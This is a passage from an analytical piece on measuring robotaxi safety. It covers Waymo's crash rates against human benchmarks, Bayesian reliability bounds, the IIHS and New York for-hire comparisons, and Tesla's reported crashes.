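Even a flawless car needs to drive a minimum distance to show that it is safer than human drivers. A count of zero passes the usual 95% test only if human drivers would be expected to have about three events over the same distance. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Austin and Atlanta, but the Austin result is stronger evidence. Waymo's mileage and benchmark in Austin imply about 3.6 expected crashes, so average human drivers would have had a 3% chance of having none. In Atlanta, the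 expected number is 1.9 and the chance is 15%.

For Waymo as a whole, expected deaths are at about this minimum, since 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths at the old national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it needs more miles and does not yet report fatal crashes separately. A proper comparison would use the fatal-crash rate on the same kinds of streets. That rate could be higher or lower, but it is unlikely to raise the expected number of deaths from three to 50.

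The California State Assembly paper says that between 2021 and June 2026, companies reported to the federal regulator two deaths in crashes involving automated vehicles. That total covers every company, so if it is complete, Waymo's cars had been in at most two fatal crashes by then. Two deaths would not distinguish Waymo from average drivers, who would have a 43% chance of two or fewer deaths over the same distance.

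With two deaths, Waymo would need the 578 million miles calculated above. At its late-November pace, it would reach that total around the middle of 2027, but only if nobody else died before then. If its cars were as dangerous as the national average, about three more people would die over the remaining miles, so another year of driving should be quite informative. Koopman's estimate of around 2 billion miles allows for a smaller improvement. Average drivers would cause about 22 deaths over that distance at the old national rate, and an operator with 13 or fewer could claim a significant difference.

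The 95% reduction in the combined category makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't measure it, because deaths make up only a small part of the 58 expected crashes. If all three of Waymo's crashes in the category had been fatal, the reduction would still be 95%, although the number of deaths would be about what the national rate predicts. Waymo has a good reason for combining deaths with serious injuries, since a car that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if Waymo counted only the injuries.

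Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are reassuring about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but a sample of human crashes cannot include deaths that only a computer driver would cause.

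All of these counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. A fatal crash counts the same whether a speeding driver hit a stationary robotaxi or the robotaxi hit someone on a crossing. This is the right way to compare rates, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit but not at fault. If an operator excluded crashes its vehicles didn't cause but left such crashes in the benchmark, its vehicles would look safer relative to human drivers than they are.

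Koopman objects to using blame to assess safety at all. A robotaxi could be 49% responsible for a crash, and its operator could round this down to none. If another driver runs a red light, Koopman thinks it is useful to ask whether the robotaxi had time to stop and did so. Answering that requires investigating each crash. When there have been only one or two deaths, these investigations may be more informative than the fatality rate.

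### An even chance of as much again

A confidence bound shows which failure rates are implausible given a system's record. A passenger or regulator may care more about how likely a clean record is to continue. Estimating that requires Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior) and then uses the evidence to revise those probabilities (the posterior).

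Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They represented ignorance with a flat prior, which gives every failure rate λ the same weight. A program with rate λ survives for t₀ with probability e^(−λt₀), so the clean run multiplies the weight of each rate by that amount. The posterior density is then t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over this distribution gives

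P(no failure in the next t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 95% chance of no failure, the assessor can look ahead only t₀/19, or about 53 hours.

The same formula works with miles in place of hours, so a clean record is less reassuring when a fleet is growing. A fleet that stays the same size and has had ten clean years has an even chance of ten more. If a fleet's total mileage doubles every year, it drives as far in the next year as in its whole history. It therefore has an even chance of its first failure within a year, however many clean years came before, and only a one-in-eight chance of staying clean for three.

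Waymo's published mileage more than doubled in 2026, from 127 million miles in the results available in January to 271.3 million through June. On the flat prior, any kind of failure that had not happened in the first 127 million miles had a 53% chance of happening before the later total, even if the cars became no more dangerous per mile. A fast-growing operator should expect to keep encountering new kinds of failure, and to encounter them sooner, in calendar time, than it might suppose from a clean record.

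The result depends on the flat prior, which Littlewood and Strigini themselves called "rather unrealistic". It gives a lot of weight to systems too unreliable for any competent company to release. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance of another clean run of the same length from 50% to 71%.

Real prior knowledge helps, but the assessor needs a lot of it. In one example, the goal is a system with an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and engineers can test it for only 1,000 hours. One prior that meets this goal after the test already gives the system a 46% chance before it, so the test adds almost nothing.

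Large fleets help justify such ambitious goals. The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought the basic message still held. They also said that, contrary to a common misreading, they had never set a fixed numerical limit on how much reliability anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

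### Combining driving with what people already know

Before a company puts a driverless car on the road, its engineers test it in simulation and on closed tracks, and they may also build a simpler safety monitor that stops the car if the main software misbehaves. This work should count as evidence of safety, but an assessor can rarely turn it into a precise probability for every possible crash rate. An assessor who instead chooses a prior for mathematical convenience can introduce optimistic assumptions that nobody intended.

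Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to cars. The assessor states a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot realistically fall. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

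For a fleet with no deaths, the worst prior is simple. It puts the favourable probability θ exactly at the goal, the highest rate the assessor's belief allows, and the remaining doubt just above the rate p that the operator wants to rule out. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

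θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal ε at a hundredth of that. If we start out 90% confident that the fleet meets the goal, it must drive 69 million miles without a death for us to be 95% confident that it is no worse than human drivers. If we start out 10% confident, it must drive 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million is between the two, although its confidence level has a different meaning.

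The figure of 69 million miles is low because the assessor was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than people, so the driving only had to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. From this starting point, a clean record, however long, can never justify a claim that the cars are safer than the goal. Deaths also greatly increase the mileage required. With one death, showing a rate below 0.412 per 100 million miles takes 3.88 billion miles with this method, compared with 1.15 billion using a flat prior.

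The weak point is the prior confidence. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the probability of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, but admits a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the probability is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. Safe operation is valuable largely because it reduces that doubt. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where advance assessments were badly wrong.

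The other questionable assumption is that each mile is an independent test. Thousands of cars running the same software through similar traffic may repeat much the same test many times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor has any doubt about independence, a long enough record without failures starts to reduce confidence in a low failure rate, because it is also evidence that the miles are alike. If the record includes occasional failures, confidence can keep growing towards certainty.

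### Expanding in steps

Airlines start flying a new aircraft before there is proof that it will be safe for its whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* describes certification as needing only enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when few of the aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

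Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this practice into a method for deciding how fast a fleet of autonomous vehicles can grow. The decision-maker chooses an acceptable chance of a mishap, such as 5%. The method then calculates how much further the fleet can drive before the risk reaches that level, a distance they call the confidence horizon. In the simplest version, the only other input is the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If there is such a fault, the method assumes the worst about the failure rate.

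For a given starting confidence, the distance an assessor can expect a system to drive without a mishap is a fixed multiple of the distance it has already driven without one. An assessor who began 92% sure that there was no dangerous fault can be 95% confident that the system will drive five times as far again without a mishap. One who began only 50% sure can be 95% confident about a further fifth of the past distance.

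How long this lasts depends on how the fleet grows. In the table below, the figures for constant and steadily growing fleets come from Bishop and colleagues. The last column applies the same multiples to a fleet whose total mileage doubles every year.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Driving covered at 95% confidence, as a multiple of the past | Constant fleet, after one clean year | Fleet growing by a steady number of cars, after one clean year | Total mileage doubling yearly, after any number of clean years |
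|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 years | 0.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 82% | 1 | 1 year | 0.4 years | 1 year |
| 92% | 5 | 5 years | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 93% | 10 | 10 years | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |

After ten clean years, the periods for the constant and steadily growing fleets would be ten times as long. The periods for the doubling fleet would stay the same however many clean years passed, because each year's extra evidence would only be enough to cover the larger fleet.

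A company can keep its horizon longer by adding vehicles in stages. In one example from the study, a company runs five vehicles on a protected site, such as a mine, for two years and then starts adding ten a month. The horizon immediately drops to 10 months. If the company instead adds three a month for a year before moving to ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The slower schedule gives it more time to notice a problem before it uses up the risk it has accepted.

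Public roads are harder, because hardly anyone would believe that a robotaxi has no dangerous fault. For a short trial, Bishop and colleagues instead rely on confidence that the accident rate is very low. Their decision-maker is 80% sure that the rate is no more than one per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no mishap, so the cars can drive three times as far as they already have. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, which large operators passed long ago.

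The method also assumes that the vehicles stay the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later extensions that use evidence from before a software change to assess the new version, if the assessor has reason to believe the change was an improvement.

Even if the car never changes, someone has to decide what counts as a mishap. The calculations of Bishop and colleagues cover only mishaps caused by the self-driving system's design, so they exclude a crash in which a reckless driver hits the car. After two deaths, an operator's record could therefore still count as free of mishaps, or could have stopped counting as such after the first death, depending on what investigators conclude about each crash.

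## What robotaxi crash records show

Luck cannot plausibly explain the gap between Waymo's crash record and that of human drivers, but differences in how crashes are counted could. Robotaxi companies and police departments record different things after a collision, and the drivers robotaxis replace may differ from a city's average driver. Researchers have handled these problems in several ways, and most find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though they disagree about how much less. Nobody can yet make an equally good comparison for any of Waymo's competitors.

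Almost all the data on robotaxi crashes come from NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025, they had to report even the slightest contact. By contrast, police records omit about a third of human drivers' crashes with injuries, according to a federal estimate.

### Building a human benchmark

Waymo divides the police-reported injury crash rate in its human benchmark by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. A reported rate of 2 crashes per million miles, for example, becomes 2.9. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those benchmarks, if anything, slightly understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

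Waymo also adjusts for location by weighting the human crash rate in each area by its own mileage there. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight downtown, and do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3.5. A robotaxi that drove as well as they do, but did three quarters of its driving downtown, would have 6.5 crashes per million miles and look almost twice as dangerous as the city average. Waymo's weighting would raise the human benchmark in this example to 6.5.

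The human benchmark for a robotaxi fleet has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes it look nearly 80% worse than it is.

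Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked. Police data don't count untouched or parked vehicles either. The benchmark does not account for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then, as taxis plausibly would, the benchmark understates the risk they face.

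### Waymo's comparison

Waymo shows the confidence intervals for its results only as bars on graphs. The intervals below come from applying the exact Poisson method to the crash counts implied by its published rates, and they assume that the human benchmark is exactly right.

| Area, through June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
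|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Phoenix | 52 | 180 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% (62–78%) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 55 | 553 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% (87–93%) |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 167 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% (55–74%) |
| Austin | 11 | 68 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% (71–92%) |
| Atlanta | 7 | 56 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% (74–95%) |

Even in Los Angeles, where the interval is least favourable, Waymo's injury crash rate is less than half the human rate across the whole interval. The differences between cities come more from the human benchmarks than from Waymo's cars. Waymo's own rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. San Francisco also accounts for over half of the expected human crashes, so an error in its benchmark would affect the overall result more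 than an error in any other city's.

The estimated reduction in serious injuries and deaths is 95%, with a range of 85% to 99% by the same method. Two of Waymo's three crashes in this category were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms that someone died or had an incapacitating injury. If it cannot get the report in time, it lists the crash as unknown, so the count could still rise.

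The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo had 88. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Even a robotaxi that stops at every red light can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. The airbag data also suggest that the other vehicle often takes the more severe impact. An airbag deployed in at least one vehicle in about 80 of Waymo's crashes, but in the Waymo itself in only about 13.

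*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorted the crashes from Waymo's first 56.7 million miles into 11 types. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than for human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and no crash type in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than people. The reduction at intersections is still 96% after nearly five times as much driving. If the early result had been due to chance, the reduction would probably have shrunk by now.

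Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. In a study by Swiss Re and Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. That is a 92% reduction in injury claims, but with only two claims, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%. These were liability claims, which cover harm that people blamed on Waymo, so they mostly leave out crashes in which someone else hit a Waymo and accepted the blame.

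### An outside count

To account for crashes that people don't report, Waymo adds them to the human total. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), instead removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the written account of each incident and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

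The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash, along with two that lacked a usable account, which left 736. They judged that people would have reported, or might have reported, only 159 of these, or 22%. Waymo's cars were driving without a human driver in 64 of the 159.

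This sorting reverses the result. Before sorting, Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. After sorting, Waymo's rate was 1.28, or 68% below the human rate (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would have reported. They were confident about only 25 of Waymo's 64 crashes, but they counted the 39 doubtful ones too. Counting only the 25 would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers. However, the federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the incidents that the researchers had judged too minor to report. Adding the same share of Waymo's discarded incidents to its total would still leave its rate 44% below the human one.

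The results for individual cities look less consistent. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although the IIHS announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%.

The Austin figure is almost no evidence of how well the cars drive, because it comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with the 84% reduction in injury crashes shown in the table above.

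The San Francisco figure comes from only 25 crashes, and its interval runs from 4% to 58% fewer crashes than human drivers, so it only just rules out no difference. But the human data cover the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself, where denser traffic would make it look worse than it was. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, which the researchers suspect was an error or a change in reporting. If the new estimate is too high, the calculated human crash rate is too low, which would also make Waymo look worse.

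### How much the benchmark matters

The IIHS study provides an independent benchmark to compare with Waymo's. Dividing the institute's human injury-crash rates by 0.68, to allow for unreported crashes, gives about 2.0 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.6 in Los Angeles, very close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. The same calculation gives 2.1 in Austin, where Waymo's benchmark is 3.25, and 1.9 in San Francisco, where it is 6.71.

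The institute's San Francisco figure covers a wider area and isn't weighted by location, both of which would lower it. This could perhaps explain a more than threefold difference, since Waymo's cars concentrate in some of the busiest parts of the city. But San Francisco affects the overall result so much that someone outside the company ought to check this explanation, using the mileage by location that Waymo publishes.

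The table below shows the reduction in injury crashes under less favourable assumptions. The last three rows use the institute's crash rates for human drivers, which exclude Atlanta and cover earlier years than most of Waymo's driving.

| Assumption | Waymo's injury crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Waymo's published method | 82% fewer |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% fewer |
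| Crashes of empty Waymos cause injuries as often as those of occupied ones | 75% fewer |
| IIHS human rates, with the correction but no location weighting | 68% fewer |
| IIHS human rates, with neither adjustment | 53% fewer |
| IIHS human rates, with neither adjustment, and no advantage from empty cars | 36% fewer |

Part of Waymo's advantage over human drivers comes from crashes in which nobody was inside the robotaxi to get hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of these caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. If the crashes with empty cars had caused injuries at the same rate as the others, Waymo would have had about 39% more injury crashes, which would erase only a small part of its lead. Teoh and colleagues also point out that exposing fewer people to injury can be a real benefit, although extra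 traffic from robotaxis could cancel it out.

The final row is deliberately too harsh on Waymo, because it assumes that people report every injury crash to the police and that Waymo's streets are no more dangerous than the regional average. Waymo still does more than a third better than human drivers. It is therefore much more certain that Waymo does better than that the difference is 82%.

### Newer cars, sober drivers and company data

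Robotaxis are newer than most cars on the road, and newer cars often have features such as automatic emergency braking, so part of the difference might come from the vehicle rather than the software. When Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, the reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property-damage claims and 90% for bodily-injury claims.

The average driver may be the wrong benchmark for Waymo, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as the standard in some of its simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as the right measure of how people actually drive.

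Waymo's lead over a good human driver is less certain than its lead over the average one. By Waymo's figures, sober and attentive drivers would match its cars only if they had less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. That seems unlikely, because careful people still get hit by careless ones. Under the assumptions in the table least favorable to Waymo, they would need only about a third fewer injury crashes than average, and many of them probably meet that standard.

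Critics also point out that Waymo produced much of the research. Its staff chose the method, and even the IIHS study relies on its mileage figures. But the crash counts come from reports that federal law requires. For misreporting alone to explain the gap between Waymo and its benchmark, the company would have had to hide about 841 injury crashes or drive only 49 million miles while claiming 271 million.

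Companies have withheld information before. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. An incomplete report can hide an important failure, but it would take hundreds of incomplete reports to change a crash rate this much.

Averages can also hide conditions in which automated cars do badly. Gizmodo describes a study that matched automated vehicles' crashes with similar human ones and found fewer accidents overall. But the study found that automated vehicles' accident rate was 5.25 times the human rate at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times when turning. The turning result seems to conflict with Waymo's 96% reduction at intersections, though the categories differ and the study covered automated vehicles more generally.

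To tell whether Waymo has a particular problem at dusk, one would need to know how many miles its cars and human drivers each drove at dusk on the same streets. The IIHS researchers found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, but without comparable mileage for night driving, they could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove worse at night or just more often.

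### The dispute over New York's taxi drivers

Robotaxis compete most directly with taxis and ride-hail cars, so an obvious test is to compare their crash rates with those of professional drivers. Waymo argues that no public data support such a comparison across a wide range of crash outcomes. In July 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and Open Plans, a New York advocacy group, attempted one using New York City records. Open Plans' announcement, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, reported that Waymo's national rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was one and a half times that of New York's for-hire fleet, and that its rate in the San Francisco Bay Area was more than three times the fleet's.

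The national figure rested on three Waymo crashes. City Journal's rebuttal reports three crashes in 220 million miles for Waymo and 16 in 1.75 billion miles for the for-hire fleet, or 0.0136 and 0.0091 crashes per million miles. With two such crashes instead of three, Waymo's rate would have been almost the same as the for-hire fleet's. If the two fleets were equally dangerous per mile, Waymo would still have about a 36% chance of having at least three of the 19 crashes.

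The researchers knew that the numbers were small and the confidence intervals overlapped, and they acknowledged in the report that Waymo's true rate might be comparable to the for-hire drivers' rate. The announcement included a similar caveat but still described Waymo's results as "troublingly" worse.

*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the three crashes. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit the line of stopped cars. The Tesla killed someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. It would be unfair to remove this crash from Waymo's total without also removing crashes that New York's taxi drivers did nothing to cause. But when a fleet has only three crashes, one caused by someone else's reckless driving can account for the whole difference between it and another fleet.

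The report also defined serious injury differently for different groups of drivers, a problem that more miles would not have solved. For all vehicles in New York, it used a broad category that includes concussions and fractures. For the for-hire fleet, it used the taxi regulator's category of "critical injury", which means a threat to life or probable long-term disability.

City Journal noticed the effect by comparing serious crashes with fatal ones. Of the 3,188 crashes in the citywide data that caused death or serious injury, 252 were fatal, or about one in 13. In the for-hire data, 15 of 16 were fatal. Taken literally, this would mean that when New York's for-hire drivers cause a death or serious injury, the crash is almost always fatal. The same mismatch would explain the report's claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than the average New York driver.

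If for-hire cars had the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as the rest of the city, they would have had about 190 serious crashes instead of 16. City Journal concludes that Waymo is about eight times better on this measure. That estimate is also shaky, because professional drivers may have a different mix of crashes and the city's broad category may not match Waymo's. The definition of a fatal crash is less open to dispute. Waymo had two fatal crashes in 220 million miles and the for-hire fleet had 15 in 1.75 billion. These rates are almost equal, but two crashes are far too few to establish that Waymo and the for-hire fleet are equally safe on this measure.

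The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026). The retraction seems to cover the whole comparison, including a finding in Waymo's favour that it had 0.71 injury crashes of all kinds per million miles nationally, compared with 2.15 for New York's for-hire cars. The problems the researchers cite concern only deaths and serious injuries, so this finding may well survive, but it compares driving in different cities, which Waymo itself advises against.

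By December, Open Plans' web page for the report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, described Waymo's preliminary record as "encouraging" and called for more miles in more conditions. It still said that for-hire drivers are safer than everyday ones. City Journal's reading of the report's own data points slightly the other way, at least for all injury crashes combined. Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers is still a good idea, but New York would first have to define a serious injury the same way for everyone.

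### Tesla's crashes

Tesla reports its crashes to NHTSA but does not regularly publish comparable mileage, so outsiders have had to estimate its crash rate. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, including one with a cyclist and one with an animal. The fleet had driven about 500,000 miles with a safety monitor in every car, or roughly 18 crashes per million miles. A later estimate of 14 crashes in 800,000 miles gives almost the same rate.

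Fortune (2026) compared those 14 crashes with Tesla's own figure for human drivers and with a federal estimate that human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles. Tesla's crash rate would be eight times the human rate under the federal estimate.

The factor of eight is almost certainly too high. One crash every 500,000 miles is two per million miles, which is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes and well below the rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles. The comparison therefore seems to count crashes when it should count crashed vehicles. Correcting this would reduce the factor to about five. About half of all crashes also go unreported, and allowing for that would reduce the factor to between two and three. But these cars had a person aboard whose job was to prevent crashes, which should have lowered their crash rate.

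Newer data separate crashes with and without a human monitor aboard. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, uses federal reports to count 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026. Another 19 crashes happened with monitors aboard, for a total of 43 since July 2025. The driverless rate is about 12 crashes per million miles, with an interval of roughly 8 to 18.

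According to Hubbard, Waymo's third-quarter rate in California was 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published data in this form. Tesla's rate was about twice as high, even though it comes from federal reports, which now have a threshold for property damage, while California counts every contact. But Waymo's rate was 10.3 in the previous quarter, which is within the interval for Tesla's rate. The two companies also drive in different cities, and Tesla seems to report some trivial incidents despite the threshold.

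Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes minor crashes in which one Tesla touched an SUV at 0.4 mph, another hit a pothole at 5 mph, and a third was hit from behind by another driver. Four of the eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, happened under human supervision, so they don't belong in the driverless total. Some crashes were more serious, including one at only 5 mph in Austin that sent someone to hospital.

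Tesla looks much better if we count only crashes with injuries. Motorhead mentions one such driverless crash. If that was the only one, Tesla's rate was about 0.5 per million miles, similar to Waymo's 0.52 in Austin. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would have had about six or seven injury crashes over the same distance, and the chance of one or fewer would be about 1%. At the IIHS rate for Austin, corrected for under-reporting, they would have had about four, and the chance of one or fewer would be about 8%. Tesla's driverless cars may therefore have injury crashes less often than human drivers, but minor crashes more often than Waymo's cars. One injury crash is too few for a firmer conclusion, and the reports do not always give the severity of injuries.

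Tesla claimed in July that its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents." By Motorhead's count of the federal reports, the driverless cars had three crashes in May and three in June, so Tesla had reported at least six crashes to the government before Compton covered the claim. All six may have been minor, but a company can always claim a good record if it decides which crashes are notable.

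Tesla's driverless cars may be crashing less often per mile, even though their crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. Motorhead argues from those monthly counts that the robotaxis are getting worse. But Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles at the start of September, by which time the cars had had about 18 crashes. If the total mileage was close to 2 million by the end of the month, they had only six crashes in almost a million miles in September. Some reports may have arrived late and the mileage figures may not be consistent, so this is weak evidence of improvement, but it is enough to undermine a claim of deterioration based on monthly counts.

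In five of the reported crashes, a remote operator was driving the Tesla. In two of those cases, the company mentioned the operator only in the written account and not in the relevant field. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Companies file these reports only after crashes, so Loynds's observation that every remote takeover in Tesla's reports ended in a collision does not show how dangerous remote driving is. Judging that would require the number of takeovers that ended safely.

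### Whether larger operators crash less

Waymo drives far more than Tesla and appears to have a lower overall crash rate, but two companies are not enough to establish a pattern. Mileage is also only one of the differences between them, since Waymo has operated for longer, uses different sensors and drives in different places.

The IIHS researchers found that Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that people would or might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They had no usable mileage for Cruise, so they could not calculate its crash rate. At Waymo's 2023 rate of 1.75 crashes per million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive 23 million miles to have 41 crashes. Waymo had driven only about 10 million miles by the end of 2023, and Cruise had stopped its driverless service that October. Cruise therefore probably had a higher crash rate than Waymo. If it also drove less, this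 would fit the idea that larger operators are safer, but its true mileage could change that conclusion.

| Operator and period | Crashes counted | Driverless miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, July 2021 to 2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 64 that people would or might report | 50 million | 1.28 |
| Cruise, July 2021 to 2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 41 that people would or might report | Not available | Unknown |
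| Waymo in California, July to September 2026 (Hubbard) | 201 contacts of any kind | 33.3 million | 6.0 |
| Tesla, through September 2026 (Motorhead) | 24 federally reported | Nearly 2 million | About 12 |

Waymo's history provides some evidence that a fleet can become safer as it grows. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024 while its mileage more than quadrupled, though chance could explain a fall of that size. The drop in California in the summer of 2026 is too large to be chance, but a different mix of roads and more driving without passengers may have contributed to it. Even a clear link between size and safety would not show whether experience makes an operator safer or a good safety record allows it to grow.

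Data from more companies would help answer this, but most of them do not publish their mileage. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, because NHTSA designed it mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. A single crash can reveal a defect, but calculating a crash rate requires mileage. Zoox had ten crashes in the IIHS sample that people would or might have reported, including some with a human driver aboard. That would be a poor record over 2 million miles and a very good one over 20 million, but the federal database does not show which figure is closer to Zoox's actual mileage.

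California's mileage reports cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for Tesla's driverless service, because the company cannot yet offer paid driverless rides in the state. Dividing driverless crashes by a total that combines supervised and driverless miles would make the rate look too low.

Voluntary disclosure also distorts the comparison. Companies with good crash rates have more reason to publish their mileage than companies with bad ones, so the rates that researchers can calculate may come disproportionately from safer operators. But a company that withholds its mileage could also be safe and just too small to show it, so the lack of data is not good evidence that its cars are dangerous.

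Crash counts without mileage are unreliable even for tracking one company over time. When NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, companies no longer had to report many minor incidents, so their totals could fall without any change in how the cars drove. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage every month, broken down by location and whether anyone was supervising the car. They also want NHTSA to distinguish remote driving from remote advice and to stop companies from redacting entire accounts of crashes. Reading every account by hand was manageable for 977 incidents, but they do not think it can continue as the fleets grow.

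## Disengagements and the measures that replaced them

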